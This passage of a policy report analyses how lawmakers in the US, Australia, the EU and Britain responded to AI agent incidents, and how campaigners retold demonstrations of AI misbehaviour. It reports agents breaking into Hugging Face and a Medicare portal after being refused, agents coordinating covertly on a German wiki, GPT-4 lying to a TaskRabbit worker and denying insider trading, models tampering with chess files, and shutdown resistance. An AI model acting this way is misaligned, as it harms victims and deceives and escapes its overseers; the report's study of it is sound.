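Commerce would have had trouble using its emergency powers. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack did far less harm than that, so the secretary would have had to find that the same agents were about to do something much worse.

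### The fight over state laws

Almost all the early opposition to Obernolte and Trahan's project was about preemption. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group, which supports rules for frontier AI, ran advertisements against the draft in Trahan's home state. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

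The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause so that it barred states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. But those three subjects are the core of state frontier AI laws, and Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

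Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel on December 1 that states might define AI products differently and that compliance costs would hit small firms hardest. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

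That estimate has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. It covers state AI laws in general, and the group counted 131 passed in 2025. The Act would preempt only a few laws about catastrophic risk, and this would not help small firms much because hardly any of them train models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Opponents worry about what happens if the federal law turns out to be weak. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in some ways, since it requires audits and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. But if a new kind of incident exposed a gap in the rules, states could not fill it, and Congress seldom returns to a subject quickly.

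On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would replace the original clause with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

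A federal floor, which would allow stricter state laws but not weaker ones, would be hard to apply to a state law that is stricter on one point and weaker on another. For example, a state might require audits of much smaller developers than the federal law does but give them a month to report an incident, which is longer than the federal law allows. A court would need to know whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

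The change also removes much of what the industry hoped to gain. Companies might accept federal audits in exchange for a single national standard, but if federal law only sets a minimum, they would face the audits and still have to follow stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The outline appeared sixteen days after an election that gave her party control of the next House, which probably made his support less important to her.

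Lieu has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 he said federal rules could replace state rules once Congress had set a reasonable standard. By November 2026 he was rejecting any bill that would stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard, and was drafting a testing and auditing bill that would set a federal minimum.

### September's proposals

The September proposals are easier to connect to the attack. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9 and cited Hugging Face as an example of AI systems launching a cyberattack without humans noticing. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop ways to find and control agents. The agency would write guidelines for organizations on how to track agents, verify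 who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

This bill comes closest to addressing OpenAI's actual failure, which was not noticing the problem. But its guidelines are for organizations that use agents, not for frontier developers, and a developer could ignore them unless another law made them binding.

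Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went much further on September 3, when they announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence". They defined this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The ban would bind frontier developers, but it would be difficult to enforce because developers and regulators could argue for years about whether a model had matched human performance. By mid-September, lawmakers had not formally introduced either this ban or the Stop Rogue AI Act.

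In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working to revive an earlier AI safety bill. John Kennedy had a separate bill, and Warner had another with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. None of these had become law by early December.

Josh Hawley focused on who should pay for harm. He opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, and held a hearing on September 30. The audits and incident reports in the two House bills are meant to prevent harm, whereas his liability proposal would let victims sue afterwards and relies on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. Such a rule might have applied to OpenAI even though the attack began in a test, because Hugging Face was harmed either way. But a company that came close to causing a disaster would owe nothing if nobody was hurt.

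### The White House

President Trump began trying to limit AI regulation well before the attack. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these measures was a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws himself (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

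The attack did not change Trump's position. When leading AI executives called for slower development in September, he wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

On September 29, however, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is a voluntary pledge with no legal force.

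The accord's promises resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, which shows how far the idea of outside audits had spread. Under the bill, the largest developers would need a government-licensed verifier and could face fines of $1 million a day. But the accord is not legally binding, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. The accord may have made legislation less likely by letting opponents argue that the companies had already dealt with the problem.

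On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. On September 30 Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The investigation was probably not a response to the Hugging Face attack, since Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Such an investigation can lead to action against particular companies, but it does not create general duties for frontier developers.

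### Why Congress had passed nothing

The simplest reason is that Congress had little time. By mid-September the House had one working week left before it recessed until after the November 3 elections. Even the Oil Pollution Act took much longer than five months to pass.

The division among Republicans mattered more than the division between the parties. Republicans Obernolte, Moran and Lawler each have a bill with a Democrat, but the Republicans who set the agenda were less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump was calling the main argument for such legislation a hoax.

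A Republican AI bill in Utah had already failed after the White House opposed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. His bill passed a state House committee without dissent, but on February 12 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The dispute may have helped Fiefia politically, and at least did not keep him from winning a June primary against a sitting Republican senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

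The question of preempting state laws made agreement harder even among people who wanted federal rules. Seven weeks after attacking Obernolte and Trahan's draft, Carson praised the AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves state laws almost entirely alone. Many safety advocates preferred having no federal law to having one that blocked state laws.

Competition with China also worked against limits on American developers. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Even lawmakers who want safety rules tend to promise that the country will keep its lead. Politicians can easily campaign against slowing the American industry if voters believe that China will not slow down.

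The same rivalry can produce support for binding rules when they restrict Chinese buyers. In November a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and sales of AI chips to China led to a bipartisan effort to put stricter export controls in the annual defense bill. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding chip restrictions. Lieu was still asking for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act. By then the agents' attack was competing for attention with the Nvidia scandal, which suited proposals unrelated to controlling AI systems.

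### What the states did

States passed several AI laws in 2026, but the main ones were complete or nearly complete before July 21:

| State | Timing | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Enacted by June | Tells officials to study whether independent verification of AI would work |
| Connecticut | Signed after May 7 | Regulates AI broadly |
| Colorado | Signed May 14 | Replaces a stricter 2024 law with one based on notices |
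| Illinois | Passed by the legislature by June | Requires outside audits of frontier developers |

These measures had different origins. Illinois extended an approach that California and New York had already taken. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the Illinois bill as part of a busy few weeks that also included a White House order on AI security. Virginia wanted to find out whether the idea was feasible before requiring anything. Colorado moved toward lighter rules while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over its earlier law, and EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed his state's bill after Schruers's trade group had asked for a veto because the bill would add to a "fragmented regulatory environment".

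Illinois's law matters most here because it binds frontier developers and includes the audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The strongest American rules on frontier models came from states that had begun work before the attack. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in 2027. That will better test whether the attack has changed any minds, because the legislature will consider much the same proposal as before.

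### Applying the five questions

Lawmakers named the AI systems' own conduct as the problem. Lieu warned that AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention", although the OpenAI agents are not known to have resisted a shutdown. His bill covers what companies must be able to do to their models, not hackers' misuse of them.

| Proposal | Do its sponsors cite the attack? | Does it postdate the disclosure? | Would it bind frontier developers? | Latest known status |
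|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Yes | Introduced after, drafted before | Yes, if they sell access to the model | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Its official summary does not | Introduced after, based on a June draft | Yes | Sent to two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Not a stated reason in their summary as reported | Yes | Yes | Announced September 3 |
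| Stop Rogue AI Act | Yes | Yes | No, it calls for guidelines | Announced September 9 |

None of the four bills had become law. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one that both clearly began after the disclosure and cites the attack, and it is the weakest. The strong bills either existed before the disclosure or have other stated purposes.

Lawmakers still did more after the Hugging Face attack than they had after Sydney or the blackmail tests. Members of both parties used an AI system's disobedience as their main public argument for imposing binding rules on the companies that build such systems. That supports part of the optimists' forecast, that lawmakers would take up prepared drafts that bind developers. But the White House accord fits the pessimists' forecast that companies would offer voluntary pledges while bills stalled.

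### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Lau and colleagues give their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and votes. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

Lieu did not want to wait for the new members of Congress, and said on November 9 that the AI Kill Switch Act could pass in the weeks before they arrived. If it does not, it will expire on January 3 like every other unfinished bill. He will then have to reintroduce it, though he could then correct the exclusion for testing.

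Democrats have also promised investigations, including of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony, so they could look into questions that the investigators at OpenAI's offices were not allowed to examine, such as how well the company responded. It is not yet clear who would lead the investigations. Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some of the incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority.

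The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of House members, plans to gather information from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when an AI system malfunctions, and to advise Congress on how to respond. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus has no power to make a company answer questions, but it could shorten the period in which the company's own announcement is the only account available.

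Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Trump remained president after the election, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. A floor for state laws may please Democrats, but it makes those Republican votes harder to find.

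At the panel on December 1, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, did not expect a president to sign one in that time (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia thought the states would do more, and Democrats had just taken full control of six more state governments.

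## The Medicare intrusion in Australia and responses in Europe

On September 24, 2026, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, their public health insurance system. The intrusion had happened in June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and had done very little damage. But unlike Hugging Face, the victim was a government, and it was already planning AI legislation. Australia had no AI regulator or AI-specific law, while the European Union had both.

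### An agent looking for health statistics

OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, offers statistics to researchers. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on June 19, which was still June 18 in the United States.

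OpenAI later told the agency that the agent could make the server carry out instructions by sending them through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. An OpenAI spokesperson said the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to regain access. The government has not contradicted this, but has not published its own full review.

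Accounts of the other websites differ. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI breached at least four government sites, including the Medicare portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent's contact with the other three seemed "entirely normal" and involved only public information. TimesLIVE's description is probably too strong and Marles's too generous, since the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of the three.

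The intrusion was spontaneous, because OpenAI was testing the agent on research, not hacking. It is less clearly misbehavior than the Hugging Face case, where the agents' instructions ruled out other approaches. OpenAI has said only that its models "took actions we did not intend", not whether it had told this agent to respect access restrictions. But the portal had refused the agent's requests, and an operator who asks for research on health spending would not normally expect a break-in.

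### How the news reached the prime minister

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began looking for similar ones, and it found the intrusion by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 (US time) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
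| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Marles and Altman met about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. By then OpenAI had known about the intrusion for about three weeks, though Altman himself may not have. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

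### What angered politicians most

Albanese criticized the agent, the company and his own government's defenses. He said the agent had run into blocks on the site but "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion seems to have angered ministers most. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Albanese complained about both the wait and the use of a public mailbox, which he called "unacceptable". Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right people, and that OpenAI had failed to do so. Ministers also condemned the intrusion but kept reassuring people about it. Marles called it "utterly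 unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor", though nobody in the government described the delay as minor.

Ministers had an obvious reason to prefer this complaint, because the government had failings of its own. The portal was an old system, and Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But the government's slowness doesn't excuse OpenAI for waiting four weeks to send the email after it recorded the incident.

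Some critics outside the government cared more about the agent's conduct. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 after Altman declined to appear. Kwon began by apologizing and told members that "our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice of future breaches, more monitoring during training, and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

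Kwon also supported mandatory reporting. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome it and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

### From existing laws to a new regulator

In December 2025, Australia's Labor government had dropped plans for tougher rules on high-risk uses of AI and said it would rely on existing laws (TimesLIVE, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025).

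The Australian government changed direction in July 2026, before anyone in Canberra knew about the intrusion into the Medicare portal. On July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI in a speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). He promised legislation early in 2027, but talked mainly about data centers' use of energy and water, and about artists' control over work used to train AI. He said the government was not trying "to legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". Charlton wanted to address safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", according to an article on the website of Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament.

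The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have altered this approach. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, responded on July 24 with a notice to businesses and government about the opportunities and risks of AI agents. That month a group of ministers also published a list of AI safety priorities. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, says they included privacy, workplace safety, surveillance pricing and a duty of care for digital services. None was a specific duty on frontier developers.

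On November 10 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It would be able to impose large penalties on companies that broke safety obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that it had ordered because of the intrusion. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six proposed obligations:

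- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules

The review told the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review named misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents as possible subjects. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this created no duty and set no start date. Some headlines made mandatory reporting sound further along than it was.

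A reporting rule would address the four weeks between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the eight weeks before the company noticed the intrusion. To shorten that earlier delay, Australia would need to require monitoring, which the first of the six obligations might cover.

The review also suggested a criminal offense of "failure to prevent", under which a company could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when an agent breaks in and no employee meant it to. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

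The conservative opposition welcomed the new safeguards in November, though its cybersecurity spokesman, Aaron Violi, wanted them to "promote rather than stifle innovation". In July the opposition's leader, Angus Taylor, had mocked Albanese's new Office of AI as "an office inside his own office", according to The Nightly's *Albanese announces AI Office and national standards*.

| Question | Answer for the Medicare intrusion |
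|---|---|
| Did the public name the system's own conduct as the problem? | In part: ministers and experts did, but ministers seemed angrier about OpenAI's delay |
| Did lawmakers cite the event? | Yes, the prime minister and several ministers did |
| Did their proposals postdate it? | The plan for an AI bill did not, but the safety regulator and the reporting proposal did |
| Do the proposals bind frontier developers? | Yes, as the government described them |
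| Were the proposals enacted? | No, the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 |

Australia's response is better evidence that an incident changed policy than anything in Washington. In July the government wanted to spread AI safety across its existing agencies. By November it wanted a single regulator, citing a review that existed only because of the intrusion. The government was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and public anger about data centers, and Albanese pointed to the American midterms as proof that AI companies need community support. But the intrusion probably explains why a bill mostly about energy, water and copyright gained a section on agents that misbehave.

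Harm cannot explain the strength of the reaction. In 2022 criminals stole personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people from Medibank, a private insurer, while the OpenAI agent is not known to have seen any patient's record. The Medibank theft and another at the phone company Optus did, however, lead Parliament to raise the maximum penalties for serious privacy breaches before the end of that year. Parliament could move quickly because it only had to amend an existing act with an existing regulator, whereas an AI safety regulator has to be built from scratch.

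### The European Union's existing duties

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission was due to gain the power on August 2, 2026, to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

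A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI signed. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to changed goals among the possible sources. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the consequences:

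| What the model helped to cause | First report due after the developer learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the agent had instead broken into a statistics portal run by the French health ministry, OpenAI would have known whom to notify. If the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would also have had to report it by August 17, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

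OpenAI might have had two defences, though. It could argue that a breach exposing file names and aggregate statistics was not serious. It could also point out that the model was unreleased, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agent was on the live internet. But the act defines such testing narrowly, as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, so a regulator could not be sure of winning that argument. The act's detailed rules on loss of control may therefore not cover some of the tests in which it is most likely to begin. The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States has a similar weakness.

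One incident involved a European website, the German wiki DseWiki, which agents had been using as a message board. When its moderators started removing the agents' pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page. Researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down (Fortune, 2026).

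OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters reported it. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company says the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. OpenAI had signed a code with deadlines, but these depend on serious harm, and some unwanted wiki pages would almost certainly not qualify. Australia's proposal could go further than the EU's rules here, because it mentions misaligned behavior without requiring any particular damage.

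### Britain, and what a regulator changes

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute knows a great deal about these failures but cannot order a developer to fix them. OpenAI says its models reached the public internet during the institute's hacking tests under settings that had reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. The Labour Party had already promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, before the 2026 incidents, so the committee's call is weak evidence that the incidents changed minds in Britain.

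A regulator with legal powers matters most after a company has discovered an incident. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and test its models. Australia had to rely on its own investigators, OpenAI's email and a witness OpenAI chose to send. But having a regulator does not guarantee that the public will learn more, because companies' reports to the AI Office are generally confidential. Australians have an almost hour-by-hour account of parts of the Medicare affair because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's emails. Germans learned about the agents on DseWiki from outside researchers and the press.

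## How campaigners use demonstrations and incidents

Most people hear about AI misbehavior from journalists and campaigners and never read the reports in which companies and researchers describe it. Campaigners usually tell the story to ask for something. These retellings leave out details. This happened with two demonstrations from 2023, even though the people who ran them had described their limits.

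### The worker on TaskRabbit

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long safety report. The report described a test in which the model told a stranger that it was a person with poor eyesight. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit studying whether GPT-4 could act on its own, ran the test. The center later published a full record, *The TaskRabbit example*, and noted that the story had received "more attention than we anticipated".

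TaskRabbit is a website where people hire others for odd jobs. A worker there opened an account for GPT-4 with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The worker did this without asking who the customer was. But logging in to the new account meant solving more CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 could not process images. The record shows who was responsible for each step:

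| Step | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Hire a person to open the account | The researchers, in their instructions |
| Operate the web browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's typed commands |
| Check that the new account worked | GPT-4 |
| Go back to the worker for help with the CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own plan |
| Claim to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

No one told GPT-4 to lie, but when the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, it wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was and "make up an excuse". The researchers had given it a fake name, Mary Brown, so the test involved some pretense from the start. After the lie, the worker solved another CAPTCHA, but it had expired by the time the answer came, and the researcher ended the test.

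The test is fair evidence that a model could invent a suitable lie while pursuing a goal people had given it, but poor evidence that GPT-4 could have carried out the plan alone, because the testers had let people help with steps that seemed trivial. They did this to explore abilities just beyond what models could do at the time.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story in a 2024 *New York Times* article, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* His version has GPT-4 go to TaskRabbit by itself, leaves out the researcher's hint and ends with the worker helping it solve the puzzle. He concludes that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person is thinking. The journalist Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* calls the episode "maybe most frightening" among OpenAI's findings and also omits the researcher's help. The AI Incident Database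 lists the test as *Incident 498*, alongside events that happened outside laboratories.

People who tried to explain the episode also made mistakes. Futurism reported in 2023 that the model "was prompted" to hide that it was a robot, which made the lie look like obedience. After reading Rivlin, the blogger thinkingaides went back to the record and wrote in *Modern-day Ghost Stories* that the center's staff had directed GPT-4 to log in to the account. But the record shows that it was GPT-4 that decided to check the account.

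How much these omissions matter depends on what the story is used to argue. Harari used it to call for a ban on bots that pretend to be human, and the lie alone supports that. The California Assembly committee cited it in 2025 as evidence that models can evade human oversight, and for that claim the researcher's help matters a great deal.

### An insider trade at the UK summit

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Members of its Frontier AI Taskforce presented an experiment by Apollo Research to politicians, officials and technology executives. Apollo was then a new organization, and Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* reported that it worked from a shared office in Whitechapel, London.

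GPT-4 played a trader at an invented investment firm. Its supposed colleagues told it the firm was struggling, then passed it a secret tip about a merger. The model acknowledged it should not use the tip. After another message about the firm's finances, it decided that the risk of doing nothing outweighed the risk of insider trading, and it bought the shares. When asked, it denied using inside information. In a video quoted in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Apollo said that the model deceived its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so".

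The video's line is accurate about the instructions, but it leaves out several caveats that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave the BBC. His team had to search for a scenario that produced the behavior, which he found "a little bit soothing". He said the model wasn't plotting and called the result "more of an accident". He was still worried about later models, and thought the step from GPT-4 to a model whose deception would matter was not very big.

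The headline of Hogg (2023), *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, left out much of this and reads as though someone had caught a bot making a real trade. Hogg's opening also describes the study as showing how quickly people could co-opt the technology for crime, which is a worry about misuse. Apollo was worried about a model deceiving the people it worked for.

Three years later, Shkolnikov (2026) raised a more technical objection in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and then deny it, though nothing in the program favors deception. Apollo reported that GPT-4 behaved this way consistently, but Shkolnikov notes that biased coins could also make the pattern common. He wants evidence that the model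 preferred the false answer for the advantage it brought. He adds that the role and the goal both came from the prompt, so the test cannot show that GPT-4 developed a deceptive aim by itself.

Shkolnikov does not claim that models never deceive in the stronger sense. In his experiments on two families of freely downloadable models, what the listener knew could affect whether a model favored a misleading answer. A real investment firm would also give its AI trader a role and a goal, and the false answer would be a problem for the firm's compliance officer wherever the aim came from.

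There is little sign that the demonstration changed the summit's outcome. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, mentions "unintended issues of control", but officials had negotiated it before the meeting began. The demonstration probably did more for Apollo's reputation and for the idea that governments should pay people to run such tests.

A few months earlier, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had used Sydney in much the same way. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he argued that language models "may be forming their own objectives" (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He suggested that a model learns human goals along with human language, and that something in Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney had activated a "marry me" goal.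 Russell quoted the chatbot's declarations of love and mentioned Roose's attempts to change the subject, but not that Roose had first invited it to explore its darkest traits.

This omission is less serious than the ones in the TaskRabbit story, because Roose never asked for romance. Russell also wrote "may", and he used Sydney to support a proposal that would have applied to any unsafe system. It would have set basic safety requirements and removed companies that broke them from the market. In his testimony, Russell raised Sydney with the senators, who had not mentioned it in their opening statements in May. Congress did not adopt his proposal.

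### What the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 asked for

Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests, makes demonstrations for policymakers and the public as well as for other researchers. Before those tests, it had AI models play chess against a much stronger program. Some models tampered with the files that recorded the position instead of trying to play better. This kind of demonstration is easy to explain because most people understand cheating at chess. Palisade's researchers have been fairly careful in describing the models' motives, but they cannot control how other people describe the results, and headlines have referred to a "survival drive".

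Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on demonstrations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue mostly from how developers train AI systems, and the middle part of the book is a fictional story about a model called Sable that escapes its makers. They had reason to prefer argument, since they believed the public had already reacted with indifference to models that lied and tried to escape in laboratories. They want an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, which suggests that many people were curious but doesn't show how many agreed.

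Other campaigners turned the laboratory results into demands. In March 2026 a coalition that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it calls for an off switch on powerful systems and a ban on building systems that copy themselves or resist being turned off. These demands address behavior much like that seen in the shutdown tests. The coalition also called for a halt to the race toward superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support for continuing.

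ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, spends much of its time persuading legislators directly. By December 2025, more than 100 members of British legislatures had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support is one of the few measurable results of any of these campaigns, and the Hugging Face attack could not have caused it, because the attack happened seven months later.

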